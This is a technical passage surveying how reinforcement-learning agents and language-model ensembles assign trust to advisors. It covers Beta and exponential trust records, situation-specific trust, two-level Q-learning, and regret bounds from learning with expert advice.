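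When an advisee cannot check an answer, such as the answer to a factual question, it can only score an advisor by agreement with its own answer or with those of other advisors. This works if most advisors are usually right and make different mistakes. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) compared three small language models on several benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the models were right 77% to 81% of the time and their majority answer was right 82.8% of the time. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the best model was right 28.7% of the time, but the majority answer was right only 22.8% of the time because the other two models were much weaker. An advisee that scored advisors by agreement would have lowered the best one's score whenever the other two made the same mistake.

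### Averages and counts

An exponential average is the easiest record to keep. After each new score, the advisee moves its trust part of the way towards it:

new trust = (1 − *w*) × old trust + *w* × new score

If *w* = 0.1 and trust is 0.5, a new score of 1 raises trust to 0.55. The rule works with any numerical score and needs only one stored number per advisor. However, that number does not show how much evidence it is based on, so a trust of 0.7 could come from two pieces of advice or two hundred.

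If each piece of advice counts as either a success or a failure, the advisee can keep two counts instead. The Beta distribution then describes how plausible each possible success rate is. Suppose the advisee starts from a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely before it has any evidence. After *s* successes and *f* failures, its estimate is the mean of the distribution Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1):

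estimated success rate = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

An advisor with 6 successes in 8 attempts scores 7/10, slightly less than its raw success rate of 0.75. A new advisor scores 1/2, and one that has succeeded in its only attempt scores 2/3, so a single lucky answer does not put it ahead of the advisor with 6 out of 8.

The spread of the distribution measures how uncertain the advisee still is about an advisor. After 6 successes in 8 attempts, the standard deviation is 0.14. After 60 in 80, the estimate is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.05. When deciding whether to give an advisor another chance, the advisee can therefore distinguish one it hardly knows from one it knows to be mediocre.

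The uniform prior suits a group in which a typical newcomer is right about half the time. A designer who expects most advisors to be poor could start each record with the equivalent of one success and three failures. A newcomer would then score 0.25, and the advisor with 6 successes in 8 would score 7/12, or 0.58. Counting successes and failures also ignores the size of each result, so an advisor that brings nine small gains and one disastrous loss has the same record as one that brings nine large gains and one small loss.

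### Forgetting old evidence

Most advisors in these systems are also learning, so their early mistakes are weak evidence of how good their advice is now. They can also get worse, or the advisee's circumstances may change so that the same advice no longer fits. Simple counts of good and bad advice adjust slowly to these changes. If an advisor gives 90 pieces of good advice and then only bad advice, its estimated success rate falls to one half only after 90 bad pieces.

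Forgetting solves this by shrinking both counts before each new result is added. Feng and colleagues tested a Beta record that worked this way:

successes ← γ × successes + *r*

failures ← γ × failures + (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the counts include the starting values from the prior, and γ was 0.9. The sum of the two counts approaches 10, no matter how long the advisor has served. The estimate for the advisor with 90 good answers would fall below one half after 7 failures instead of 90. Once the sum has reached its limit, the estimate is the same as an exponential average with *w* = 0.1.

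The cost is a noisier estimate. An advisor that is steadily right 70% of the time would have a record that wanders around 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the advisee could not reliably tell it from one that is right 75% of the time. Feng and colleagues derive the size of this effect for a similar record, which adds a fixed amount for each right answer and subtracts it for each wrong one. If the advisor's ability stays constant, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is proportional to

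√[(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)]

This is 4.4 for γ = 0.9 and 14.1 for γ = 0.99. The longer memory gives an estimate about three times as clear, but old evidence takes 69 results instead of 7 to lose half its weight. The best value of γ depends on how fast the advisors change.

Feng and colleagues built Σ-Mem, a record for groups of language models that also takes account of the kind of question asked. In their main test, three small models answered 2,685 problems in mathematics, factual question answering and programming, and a central model chose which answer to accept. After each choice, the system learned which answers had been right. Σ-Mem had already learned from 2,963 other problems. To test whether it could recover if those lessons no longer held, the researchers took problems that the strongest model overall had answered correctly and another had got wrong, and swapped the two models' answers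 in 50%, 70% or 90% of these cases. At 90%, the strongest model's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 35.9%, and the programming model's rose from 48.4% to 75.8%.

Σ-Mem raised accuracy at the 90% level from 46.2% to 71.1% with the weakest of the five central models tested, and from 71.0% to 77.0% with the strongest. But with half of the eligible answers swapped, it lowered accuracy for four of the five models, in one case from 68.9% to 66.0%. Half of the relevant history then favoured one model and half another, and the recent evidence was as ambiguous as the old, so faster forgetting would not have helped. The test involved only one change, between the training problems and the test problems, so it shows that a record can recover after going stale, but not that it can follow an advisor whose ability keeps changing.

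The Beta record with forgetting did worse than the much cruder policy of always choosing the model that was best overall. On the original answers it achieved 51.4%, against 55.7% for the best single model. At the three levels of swapping it achieved 58.2%, 67.3% and 75.2%, against 62.9%, 69.7% and 75.8%. This is a demanding comparison, because an advisee could not have known in advance which model would be best. Feng and colleagues attribute the record's weakness to its use of one success rate for three kinds of problem. Its short memory probably contributed too, because always choosing one model also ignores the kind of problem and still did better. With only about ten results in memory, a short run of problems that suited one model was enough to change the ranking.

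A designer also has to decide what happens to an advisor's record when no feedback arrives. In another test, Feng and colleagues revealed the right answers to between 5% and 100% of the problems, but let the memory fade after every problem. Accuracy rose with the share of problems that had feedback. Fading a Beta record without new feedback leaves the estimated success rate unchanged but widens its spread, which seems right for an advisor the advisee has not consulted for a long time.

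### Advisors that are reliably wrong

A low success rate can be as informative as a high one. If an advisor chooses between two options and is wrong 90% of the time, an advisee that always does the opposite will be right 90% of the time. An advisor that is right half the time doesn't help in this way. Signed trust can fall below zero, which lets an advisee distinguish an advisor that is usually wrong from one that is right half the time.

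Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, developed a version for learners that receive no reward directly. Experts compare pairs of recorded behaviours and report which one they prefer, and the learner works out a reward function *R* from their reports. It also learns a trust value α for each expert. The probability that an expert prefers behaviour *i* to behaviour *j* is

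σ(α [*R*(*i*) − *R*(*j*)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that *i* has a reward 2 points higher than *j*. With α = 1, the model predicts that the expert will choose *i* 88% of the time. With α = 0 it predicts 50%, and with α = −1 it predicts 12%. A report from an expert with negative trust therefore counts as evidence for the behaviour the expert rejected.

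The learner adjusts its trust in the expert, α, after comparing these predictions with what the expert reported. Suppose α is 0 and the expert prefers the worse behaviour. The learner had predicted a 0.5 probability that the expert would prefer the better one, so its error is 0.5. The gradient is this error multiplied by the reward difference, 0.5 × 2 = 1, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves α to −0.1. Consistent errors by the expert push α further below zero, while random errors tend to pull it back towards zero.

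This method's predictions stay the same if the learner reverses the sign of the reward function and of every trust value, so it could fit the reports perfectly while trusting the wrong experts and learning the opposite of the intended behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. In simulations that met this condition, the method found the right signs about 99% of the time, and on four simulated control tasks it outperformed three existing methods. An advisee that observes its own rewards has an independent check, so it does not depend on a reliable majority in the same way.

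Reversal is less useful for ordinary advice about actions. If an advisor that is always wrong says "north" on a grid, the advisee can rule out north but still has three directions to choose from. Ruling out one action helps less as the number of actions grows. Hosseini and colleagues note that Yamagata and others showed in 2021 that a learner can still exploit systematically wrong advice about actions. Reversal also fails if the advisor is wrong only in some situations, since its good and bad advice may average out to a trust near zero.

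### The advisee in the 2005 system

In Oliveira and Nunes's 2005 system, advisees chose an advisor by combining their trust in it with the reward it announced.

How an agent chose depended on its stage of learning. It began by exploring alone until its performance levelled off. If it was then far behind its best peer, it became a novice, asked for advice on every action in an epoch and kept the same advisor for long periods. A novice chose the peer with the highest value of

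trust × average reward of the peer's advice × role discount

Agents closer to the best level could choose a different advisor for each state by replacing the average reward in the score with the reward the peer announced for that state. The role discount was 1 for a peer with the same role in its own team and 0.7 for any other, because partners in a team may need to behave differently. For example, a peer with the same role and a trust of 1.0 that announces 0.5 scores 0.50. A second peer, with a trust of 0.7, that announces 0.8 scores 0.56 and is chosen if it also has the same role, but scores 0.39 and loses to the first peer if it does not.

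At the end of each epoch, the advisee updated its trust with an exponential average. Oliveira and Nunes print the new evidence as the promised reward divided by the received reward, averaged over all the advised actions. If old trust has a weight of 0.9 and stands at 1.0, a promise of 0.8 followed by a reward of 0.4 gives

0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (0.8 / 0.4) = 1.1

The advisor promised twice what the advisee received, and trust went up. Inverting the ratio gives the result one would expect:

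0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (0.4 / 0.8) = 0.95

The printed ratio would favor exaggeration twice, because the selection rule multiplies trust by the promised reward. If the advisor kept promising 0.8 and delivering 0.4, its trust would approach 2 and its selection score would approach 1.6. With the ratio inverted, its trust would approach 0.5 and its selection score would approach 0.4, which is the reward the advisee receives.

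Nunes's thesis supports the inverted version. Section 4.2 defines trust as the reward achieved with the advised actions divided by the reward the advisor claims to achieve with them. A later section repeats this definition and explains that trust multiplied by the claimed reward should estimate what the advisee will get. But the formula printed beside that explanation again has the claimed reward in the numerator. The formula seems to contain a second reversal, because it gives the newest result more weight the less the advisee's choices match the advisor's. Nunes wanted trust to change slowly when the advisee had failed to copy the advisor's behaviour, since a bad result might then be the advisee's own fault.

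Even the inverted ratio is easy to exploit. An advisor that doubles all its promises starts with twice the selection score it deserves. Its score is still 48% too high after 7 updates and 12% too high after 20. An advisor can also build up trust by promising very little. If it promises 0.1 and delivers 0.4, its trust heads towards 4, and the advisee will very likely choose it the next time it makes a large promise. A cap on trust would limit this. An advisor that gains from being consulted would have a reason to try either trick, though the agents in these experiments did not.

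### Who gained from advice

In the predator-prey tests, advisees started trust at 1.0 and updated it without using the promise ratio. They multiplied it by a number slightly above 1 after an epoch in which the advisor had helped and the average reward was higher than the advisee's running average, and by a number below 1 otherwise. An agent could also tell its partner that an advisor's teammate deserved trust. Each world was a 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 grid with two predators and one prey, which fled from the nearer predator. Each scenario had 11 trials, each with 9,000 epochs of training followed by 1,000 epochs without learning or advice.

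Advice mostly helped whichever learner was weaker. On the small grid, evolutionary agents were well behind Q-learning agents when they learned alone. In a mixed group with advice, their best team's score rose 29%, from 0.316 to 0.406, while the best Q-learning team's score fell 0.1%. On the large grid, the Q-learning agents were weaker. Their best team's score rose 15% in a mixed group, and 19% when the agents could also consult a hand-written program that always moved towards the prey. The best evolutionary team's score fell 1.7% in the mixed group but rose 3.4% when the program was available.

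The traffic tests showed much the same pattern. Advice raised the average score of the evolutionary agents and made their results more consistent. With one crossing per location, the standard deviation of their scores fell from 0.051 to 0.015. With two connected crossings, it fell from 0.070 to 0.032, but the score of the best evolutionary agent also fell, from 0.33 to 0.30. Oliveira and Nunes conclude that advice can make good learners settle too early on a solution that is only locally optimal. An advisee with a perfect record of its advisors would face the same risk, because even the best available advisor's solution may be worse than one the advisee could have found alone.

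None of these comparisons isolates trust, because the agents without advice lacked the rest of the system too.

### When Nunes tested trust separately

In the thesis, Nunes placed two predators and one prey on a 15 × 15 grid in each of three separate worlds. The predators learned by evolutionary algorithms in one world, by genetic programming (which evolves small programs) in another, and by Q-learning in the third. In one set of tests, agents could ask for advice only from peers with the same role in another team, and Nunes then added trust to the choice of advisor. In another set, agents received batches of recorded examples from their advisors, and Nunes tested roles and trust separately. The scores are average rewards at the end of training.

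| Method | Evolutionary | Genetic programming | Q-learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No advice | 0.058 | 0.067 | 0.016 |
| Roles | 0.081 | 0.066 | 0.084 |
| Roles and trust | 0.072 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| Batches of examples | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.077 |
| Batches and roles | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.078 |
| Batches and trust | 0.076 | 0.066 | 0.075 |

Advice clearly helped two of the three learners. However, adding trust to roles lowered the evolutionary agents' score by 11% and the Q-learning agents' by 15%, results that Nunes calls "very poor". Without roles, trust made little difference to these agents and was slightly worse for genetic programming, though that gap is about as large as the variation between trials.

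Judging from the logs, this probably happened because one predator often began taking advice before its partner did. Its new behaviour did not fit the partner's old behaviour, so the team's performance dropped. By the time the partner started to take advice from the same team, the first predator had lost trust in its advisor and switched to another, so the two were mismatched again. The advice may have been good, but it could only work once both had adopted it. Nunes concludes that it can help to persist with an advisor after early failures, and also reports that agents using trust exchanged less information.

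In these logs, the predators also lost trust when results were disappointing, as the definition in words implies. The misprinted formula, which inverts the ratio, would have raised trust instead. The program therefore probably used the correct version. If so, the inverted ratio does not by itself explain the poor results.

Trust was one of several additions that fell short of expectations. Mixed groups of learners ended up doing no better than uniform ones, and taking advice from several peers at once brought no significant gain. Automatically changing the learning settings at each stage disturbed the agents and delayed their progress. Nunes attributes the lack of improvement mainly to the fact that agents that could communicate were already close to the best possible performance. This can explain why trust didn't help, but not why scores fell when it was added to roles.

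### Learning whom to trust from scratch

Derstroff and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched partners by giving each agent its own copy of the same task. In their method, peer learning, all the agents begin as novices. At every step an agent describes its state to its peers and collects the action each of them would take, along with its own choice. It then picks one suggestion at random, with better-rated peers more likely to win. If *v* is a peer's rating, its probability of being chosen is proportional to

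exp(*v* / τ)

The temperature τ controls how much the agent experiments. With ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the three suggestions have probabilities of 51%, 31% and 19% of being chosen. At a temperature of 0.25, these become 87%, 12% and 2%. The temperature can fall during training, so that agents try every advisor at first and become more selective later. Derstroff and colleagues compare this to a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. An advisee that always follows its current favourite will not find out that another advisor has improved.

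Three sources of ratings were tested. The critic uses the advisee's own Q value for the suggested action, so it rates each suggestion separately and keeps no record of the peer. Per-peer trust keeps an exponential average of the reward that followed a peer's advice plus the estimated value of the next state. The shared leaderboard uses the same calculation but pools the experience of all agents, which helps them identify a good or malicious peer sooner.

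Trust and the leaderboard also have a variant based on advantage. It subtracts the value that the advisee expected from its own choice:

advantage = *r* + γ Q(*s′*,*a′*) − Q(*s*,*a*)

where *a* is the action the advisee would have taken in the original state *s*. Suppose advice on an empty road leads to a score of 5.0 when the advisee expected 4.5 on its own, and advice in a jam leads to 1.6 when it expected 1.0. The raw scores make the advice in the jam look much worse. The advantages are 0.5 and 0.6, so it was in fact slightly more helpful.

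In the experiments by Derstroff and colleagues, an agent's trust in a peer depended almost entirely on the latest update, although it is nominally a record of past advice. They gave each new score a weight of 0.99, which left 1% for everything before it.

The main tests used groups of four agents and a combination of all three ratings with advantage. In four of the tasks, agents learned to make simulated bodies run or hop, and in two others they learned to find a goal in a square room. The table gives the average reward over all of training. The last column shows the results when agents picked at random among their peers' suggestions.

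| Task | Learning alone | Peer learning | Random choice of advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 9,270 | 9,014 | 9,129 |
| Walker2d | 1,558 | 2,160 | 1,970 |
| Ant | 2,694 | 2,459 | 2,109 |
| Hopper | 2,059 | 2,123 | 2,483 |
| Room, 21 × 21 | 46 | 72 | 68 |
| Room, 27 × 27 | 32 | 58 | 69 |

Derstroff and colleagues report that peer learning gave stronger results in three of the four movement tasks, but their figures show it ahead of the lone agent in only two, and the difference in Hopper is tiny compared with the variation between runs. The gains in the rooms are much clearer, but random choice did nearly as well as peer learning in the smaller room and better in the larger one. Most of the benefit there therefore seems to come from having several suggestions to try rather than from knowing whose to believe.

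A further test compared the ratings on the movement tasks, with scores scaled from 0 to 100. Lone agents averaged 59.7 and random choice 65.0, while the different ratings and combinations ranged from 62.6 to 68.2. Adding advantage lowered the score for per-peer trust from 66.4 to 62.6 but raised the score for the combination of all three ratings from 66.2 to 67.1. With five runs per version, these differences are too small to show which rating is best. All the peers started from scratch and used the same learning algorithm, so their advice was probably of similar quality, leaving little for trust to filter out.

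Trust is more useful when the advisors differ. In the room task, Derstroff and colleagues added the malicious advisor that always directed agents away from the goal. Its advice never brought a lower immediate reward, but the other agents still learned to ignore it and did better than an agent learning alone. In another test, two learning agents were grouped with a trained expert and an untrained novice, neither of which learned any further. The learners soon avoided the novice and relied on the expert. Once they had become better than the expert, they quickly stopped following it. Their short memory probably made this easier, since a long-run average would have kept the expert ranked near the top because its early advice was good.

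## How to tie trust to the situation as well as the advisor

Suppose traffic at a crossing is light 80% of the time and heavy the other 20%. An advisee can consult two advisors, whose advice succeeds at these rates:

| Advisor | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 64% |

With global trust, the advisee keeps one trust value per advisor. It learns that A is better overall, follows A everywhere and succeeds 78% of the time. With situation-specific trust, it keeps a separate value for each pair of advisor and situation. It then follows A in light traffic and B in heavy traffic, and succeeds 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88% of the time. The whole gain comes from heavy traffic, where following B instead of A raises the success rate from 30% to 80%.

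More evidence would not improve the first advisee's choice, because 78% and 64% are already the correct overall figures for this mix of traffic. If 80% of the requests came from heavy traffic instead, A would succeed 42% of the time and B 76%, so global trust would favour B. B ranks above A whenever light traffic makes up less than 62.5% of the requests. Roadworks that made heavy traffic more common could therefore change which advisor the advisee trusts more, even if neither advisor had got better or worse.

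Situation-specific trust helps only if the best advisor changes with the situation. If B succeeded only 25% of the time in heavy traffic, A would be the better choice everywhere and keeping separate records would gain nothing, however much both advisors' success rates varied between situations. The possible gain is the average amount by which the best overall advisor falls short of the best advisor in each situation, weighted by how often each situation occurs. In the example, this is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

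### Marsh's general and situational trust

Stephen Marsh distinguished general trust from situational trust in 1994, in one of the first computational models of trust, which he restates in *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of a later textbook. General trust is how far one agent trusts another without a particular context in mind. Situational trust is how far it trusts the other in a specific situation, similar to what Jøsang calls trust with a scope.

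For an agent *x*, another agent *y* and a situation α, Marsh calculates situational trust as

T*ₓ*(*y*,α) = U*ₓ*(α) × I*ₓ*(α) × T̂*ₓ*(*y*)

U is the utility of the situation, or what *x* stands to gain from it. I is the situation's importance to *x*. T̂ is *x*'s estimate of its general trust in *y*, based on past experience.

Utility and importance depend on the situation but not on the other agent, so they cannot change the order in which *x* ranks its advisors. Suppose both are 0.9 in a traffic jam. If T̂ is each advisor's overall success rate, *x*'s situational trust in A is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.63 and its trust in B is 0.52. A would come first in every other situation too. The ranking can change only if T̂ depends on the situation. Marsh suggests several ways of calculating T̂, including an average over the last few experiences of any kind and an average over experiences in similar situations.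 With the second average, *x*'s situational trust in the jam is 0.24 for A and 0.65 for B.

Marsh designed the model for deciding whether to cooperate with someone, not for choosing among advisors. The agent cooperates if its situational trust is above a threshold:

threshold = (perceived risk / perceived competence) × importance

Competence here means *y*'s competence in situation α, so the advisee has a second place to use evidence about the situation. If the risk is 0.4 and competence in a jam is 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B, A's threshold is 1.2, which Marsh would cap at 1, and B's is 0.45. The advisee would reject A and accept B even if it used their overall success rates for T̂. Importance does not affect the decision, because it multiplies both the trust and the threshold.

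### Drawing up the situations

The advisee needs a list of situations before it can keep a separate record for each one. The finest list treats every state as its own situation. Nunes and Oliveira's larger Q-learning table for traffic lights had 1,225 states, so an advisee with three peers would need 3,675 trust values. A trial of 1,600 epochs has 80,000 light cycles, so even an advisee that took advice in every cycle would collect only about 22 results per value on average. It would have hundreds for common states and almost none for rare ones, where it may need help most.

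A second option is to group similar states into clusters. *Contextual Games* (2021) gives a procedure that does this as the states arrive. The agent measures the distance from each new state to the centre of every existing cluster. If the nearest centre is within a set radius, the agent uses that cluster's record. Otherwise the new state becomes the centre of a new cluster. Suppose a controller describes a crossing by how full its two roads are and measures distance by adding the differences in fullness. With a radius of 0.3, a state of (0.1, 0.1) starts the first cluster, (0.2, 0.2) joins it, and (0.7, 0.6) starts another. The method needs no list of situations in advance, but it assumes that states with similar descriptions have the same best advisor. The clusters also depend on which states come first.

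Designers can also use existing labels, such as the type of task. This works well for the phone apps that Xia and Wang studied, because different agents were best at payments and music. Labels take little effort to use and are easy to check, but they may not match what each advisor is good at, because two payment tasks can differ more from each other than a payment task differs from a messaging task.

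Finally, a program can learn which features matter. It can use a context tree, which *An Asymptotically Optimal Contextual Bandit Algorithm Using Hierarchical Structures* (2016) describes as nested divisions with a separate model at each node. The top node might cover all traffic, the next level light and heavy traffic, and the level below that each time of day. The program combines the models' outputs, so it does not have to choose one level of detail. A neural network can instead estimate trust directly from a description of the state. But like the traffic controllers' advice, the estimate may not be based on relevant experience.

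If the situation categories are too coarse, the trust scores don't show which advisor is the expert in a given situation. A category called "weekday" that contained 80% light and 20% heavy traffic would give A and B the same scores as global trust. Splitting it into odd and even dates would halve the evidence in each category and still not show the difference between the advisors.

If an advisee divides situations too finely, it has too little evidence in each one to choose advisors reliably. Suppose it divides light and heavy traffic into so many categories that it has only one result from each advisor in each category, and it breaks ties at random. It would choose the worse advisor in 35% of the light-traffic categories and 25% of the heavy-traffic ones. Its overall success rate would be 77%, slightly below the 78% it could get from global trust. With three results from each advisor in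 each category, its success rate would be 82%. An advisee with very few results in a situation may do better if it also uses evidence from other situations.

### Two-level Q-learning

A learning agent can also treat the choice of advisor as an action to evaluate. *Two-level Q-learning* (Li, Wei and Kudenko, 2019) did this for a single learner whose advisors gave conflicting advice. The learner kept two tables. The lower table held the value of each action in each state, as in ordinary Q-learning. The upper table held the value of each advisor, and of the learner's own policy, in each state. The learner usually followed the advisor or policy with the highest value in the upper table. After taking an advisor's suggestion, it copied the value of that action from the lower table to the advisor's entry in the upper one.

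Work on groups of learners began with a single advisor. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) introduced ADMIRAL, a framework for agents that learn alongside others and have an imperfect advisor. One of its examples is firefighting, where models of how fires spread are inaccurate but still useful to a beginner. ADMIRAL has one algorithm for learning with the advisor's help and another for evaluating the advisor. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the learning in both settles on fixed values. However, an agent with only one advisor does not need to work out which advisor suits which state.

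Two years later, Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two lines of work. They pointed out a flaw in the 2019 method. The value it copied to an advisor's entry assumed that the learner would take the advisor's action once and then return to its own policy. Early in training that policy is poor, so a good advisor could look no better than a bad one. Their version updates the advisor's value separately:

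H(*s*,*k*) ← H(*s*,*k*) + α [ *r* + γ H(*s′*,*k*) − H(*s*,*k*) ]

H(*s*,*k*) is the value of advisor *k* in state *s*. The full version also keeps separate values for different actions by the other agents. Because the same advisor appears on both sides, H estimates the reward for following that advisor from that state onward.

This removes one bias but may introduce another. The learner can switch advisors at the next step, which brings back the problem Fachantidis and colleagues described, where a recommended move fails without follow-up advice from the same advisor. The 2019 values fit a learner that takes one piece of advice and then acts for itself, while the 2023 values fit one that stays with its advisor.

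Early estimates of H are unreliable, so the learner lets the advisors vote. An action's score is the highest H among the advisors who recommend it, plus each of their other H values divided by the number of visits to the state. Suppose two advisors with values of 0.5 and 0.4 recommend going north and a third with a value of 0.7 recommends east. On the first visit, north wins by 0.9 to 0.7. On the tenth visit, with the same values, north scores 0.54 and the learner goes east. As a state becomes more familiar, the learner relies less on agreement among advisors and more on its highest-rated advisor.

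The voting rule has two weaknesses. It counts visits to the state rather than tests of each advisor, so the estimate for an advisor can be poor even in a state the learner has visited often. It also works badly with negative values. On the first visit, two advisors rated −0.2 would give their action a score of −0.4, and it would lose to an action backed by one advisor rated −0.3.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also limited how long the learner depends on advice. At each step, it follows an advisor with a probability that falls steadily to zero during training. They proved that the learner's own action values eventually converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. This result requires the learner to keep visiting every state and trying every action, and it places strong restrictions on the game. The proof doesn't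 establish whether the advisor values are correct, because it covers the period after the learner has stopped taking advice. Their bounds on learning time also don't show that advice speeds up learning, because advice affects the bounds only through the time the agents take to try every combination of state and actions.

### Testing advisors with different skills

The most relevant experiments used Pommerman, a game in which players try to trap each other with bombs. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues trained each learner for 50,000 games against a standard opponent, then tested it for 1,000 games without advice. They repeated each experiment 30 times. In one test, four advisors together covered every skill needed to win, but each knew a different skill, such as escaping an enemy or collecting power-ups, and gave nearly random advice outside it. The two-level learner outperformed all the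 other methods and the advisors' average. It also did best when the advisors lacked some of the skills needed to win and the learner had to discover them itself.

These results show that a learner can combine the skills of several specialists. It is unclear how much situation-specific trust contributed, because none of the competing methods was the same learner with only one trust value per advisor. Some gave more weight to actions that more advisors recommended, and the 2019 method already had a value for each advisor in each state.

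A further test added the new parts to the 2019 method one at a time. When the advisors differed in overall quality, the new way of valuing them helped most. With the four specialists, both this and considering the other agents' actions helped. Voting made little difference there because specialists in different skills rarely agree.

With four advisors ranging from good to random, the method's lead over the best advisor was not statistically significant, and in a team version of the game it did worse than the best advisor. All the advisors in the main experiments had fixed policies. If the advisors were still learning, each of the many advisor values could go out of date, and the learner would have to revisit a state to correct the values for that state.

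### What separate records cost

The theory of learning from expert advice can be used to weigh the benefits of separate records against their drawbacks. In each round, the advisee chooses an advisor and receives a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 is the best result. Its regret is the difference between its total loss and that of the best advisor. In the simplest version, the advisee finds out after every round how each advisor's suggestion would have turned out.

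A standard method gives each advisor a weight of exp(−η*L*), where *L* is the advisor's total loss so far and η sets how quickly the weight falls as losses grow. The advisee then chooses an advisor at random in proportion to the weights. *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, proves an upper bound on regret for a version that averages the advisors' predictions. The same argument applies to expected regret when the advisee chooses at random by weight.

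The proof follows the sum of the weights, *W*, which starts at *N*, the number of advisors. After *T* rounds, *W* cannot be smaller than the best advisor's weight, so

ln *W* ≥ −η × (best advisor's loss)

A heavy loss for the advisee means that advisors with a lot of weight did badly, which makes *W* shrink. In each round, ln *W* changes by at most −η times the advisee's expected loss, plus η²/8. Adding up all the rounds gives

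ln *W* ≤ ln *N* − η × (advisee's loss) + η²*T*/8

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η gives

regret ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8

A small η makes the advisee slow to identify the best advisor, while a large one makes it overreact to individual results. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), for which the limit is

regret ≤ √(*T* ln *N* / 2)

With 4 advisors and 1,000 rounds, this is about 26. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that no method can improve on this limit in general.

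With situation-specific trust, the advisee runs this method separately in each of *S* situations and adds up the regrets. The total is largest when all the situations are equally common:

regret ≤ √(*S* *T* ln *N* / 2)

The limit therefore grows by a factor of up to the square root of *S*. With 10 equally common situations, each has 100 rounds and a limit of 8.3, for a total of 83. If one situation took up 910 rounds and the other nine had 10 each, the total would be 49.

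The increase comes from the number of possible rules. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to assign one of 4 advisors to each of 10 situations. If the advisee treated each rule as a separate advisor, the original formula would also give a limit of 83.

Regret with one set of weights is measured against the best single advisor, while regret with ten sets is measured against the best rule for choosing an advisor in each situation. By these limits, separate records are better if the best rule beats the best single advisor by more than (83 − 26) / 1,000, or about 0.057, per round. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so it would be 0.018 for 10,000 rounds and 0.18 for 100.

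In the light and heavy traffic example, the advisee stands to gain 0.10 successes per round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds. With 2 advisors, its maximum regret over those rounds rises by only 6, from 19 with one set of weights to 25 with two.

### How far to rely on these limits

These figures are upper bounds, and the actual regret may be much smaller, so comparing them cannot prove which method will do better. For example, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if the advisee knows in advance that one advisor never makes a mistake, the limit is ln *N*, or 1.4 for 4 advisors, however many rounds there are. With a perfect advisor in each of 10 situations, the limits would total 14 instead of 83.

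The basic calculation also assumes that the advisee knows how many rounds each situation will have, because it needs that number to set η. A version that adjusts η as it goes does not need the number, but its limits are about twice as high.

The extra loss rises further if the advisee sees only the result of the advice it followed, as most learning agents do. It must then estimate how the other advisors would have done. The usual method divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that advisor, and counts every other advisor's loss as zero. For example, if an advisor with a 25% chance of selection is chosen and has a loss of 1, the advisee records a loss of 4. These estimates are right on average but vary a lot. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, analyses this method. With their constants, the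 limit for one set of weights is √(2*TN* ln *N*).

The table compares the three cases for 4 advisors, 1,000 rounds and 10 equally common situations. The last column gives the gain per round above which separate records are worthwhile.

| What the advisee knows | One set of weights | Ten sets | Gain needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every advisor's result, and the number of rounds | 26 | 83 | 0.057 |
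| Every advisor's result | 53 | 171 | 0.118 |
| Only the chosen advisor's result, and the number of rounds | 105 | 333 | 0.228 |

In the third case, the advisee loses less if it hears every suggestion before acting, because when several advisors recommend the same action, its result is evidence about all of them. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe an algorithm, Exp4, whose limit is √(2*TK* ln *N*), where *K* is the number of possible actions. With 100 advisors, 2 actions and 1,000 rounds, this is 136. If the advisee learned only about the advisor it picked, the limit would be 960, which guarantees little because its total loss cannot exceed 1,000.

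### Choosing categories with the costs in mind

The formulas also show why long lists of situations are a problem. *Contextual Games* points out that limits of this kind become worthless when there are many situations, because the agent learns about each one separately.

One remedy is to consider fewer rules. Suppose the ten situations are levels of traffic from empty to jammed, and the designer expects the best advisor to change at most once as traffic builds up. The change can happen in 9 places and between 12 ordered pairs of advisors, which gives 108 rules. Adding the 4 rules that use one advisor throughout makes 112, instead of a million. If the advisee sees every advisor's result, the limit falls from 83 to 49. *An Asymptotically Optimal Contextual Bandit Algorithm Using Hierarchical Structures* applies the same idea to larger problems. It divides the situations finely but considers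 only rules that merge the parts into a few regions. If the best advisor in fact changes twice, the advisee still has the guarantee, but only in comparison with the best of the 112 rules, which is not the best rule overall.

A designer who can't choose between several lists of situations can let the advisee learn which is best. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a two-level method in which each list has its own learner and Exp4 chooses among the learners. Adding more lists adds little regret, but regret can now grow with *T*^(2/3) instead of *T*^(1/2), where *T* is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Regret can grow faster because each learner learns from actions that Exp4 chose, which may not be the ones it would have taken. In 2012 it was not known whether a better method could avoid this.

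### Advisors that may abstain

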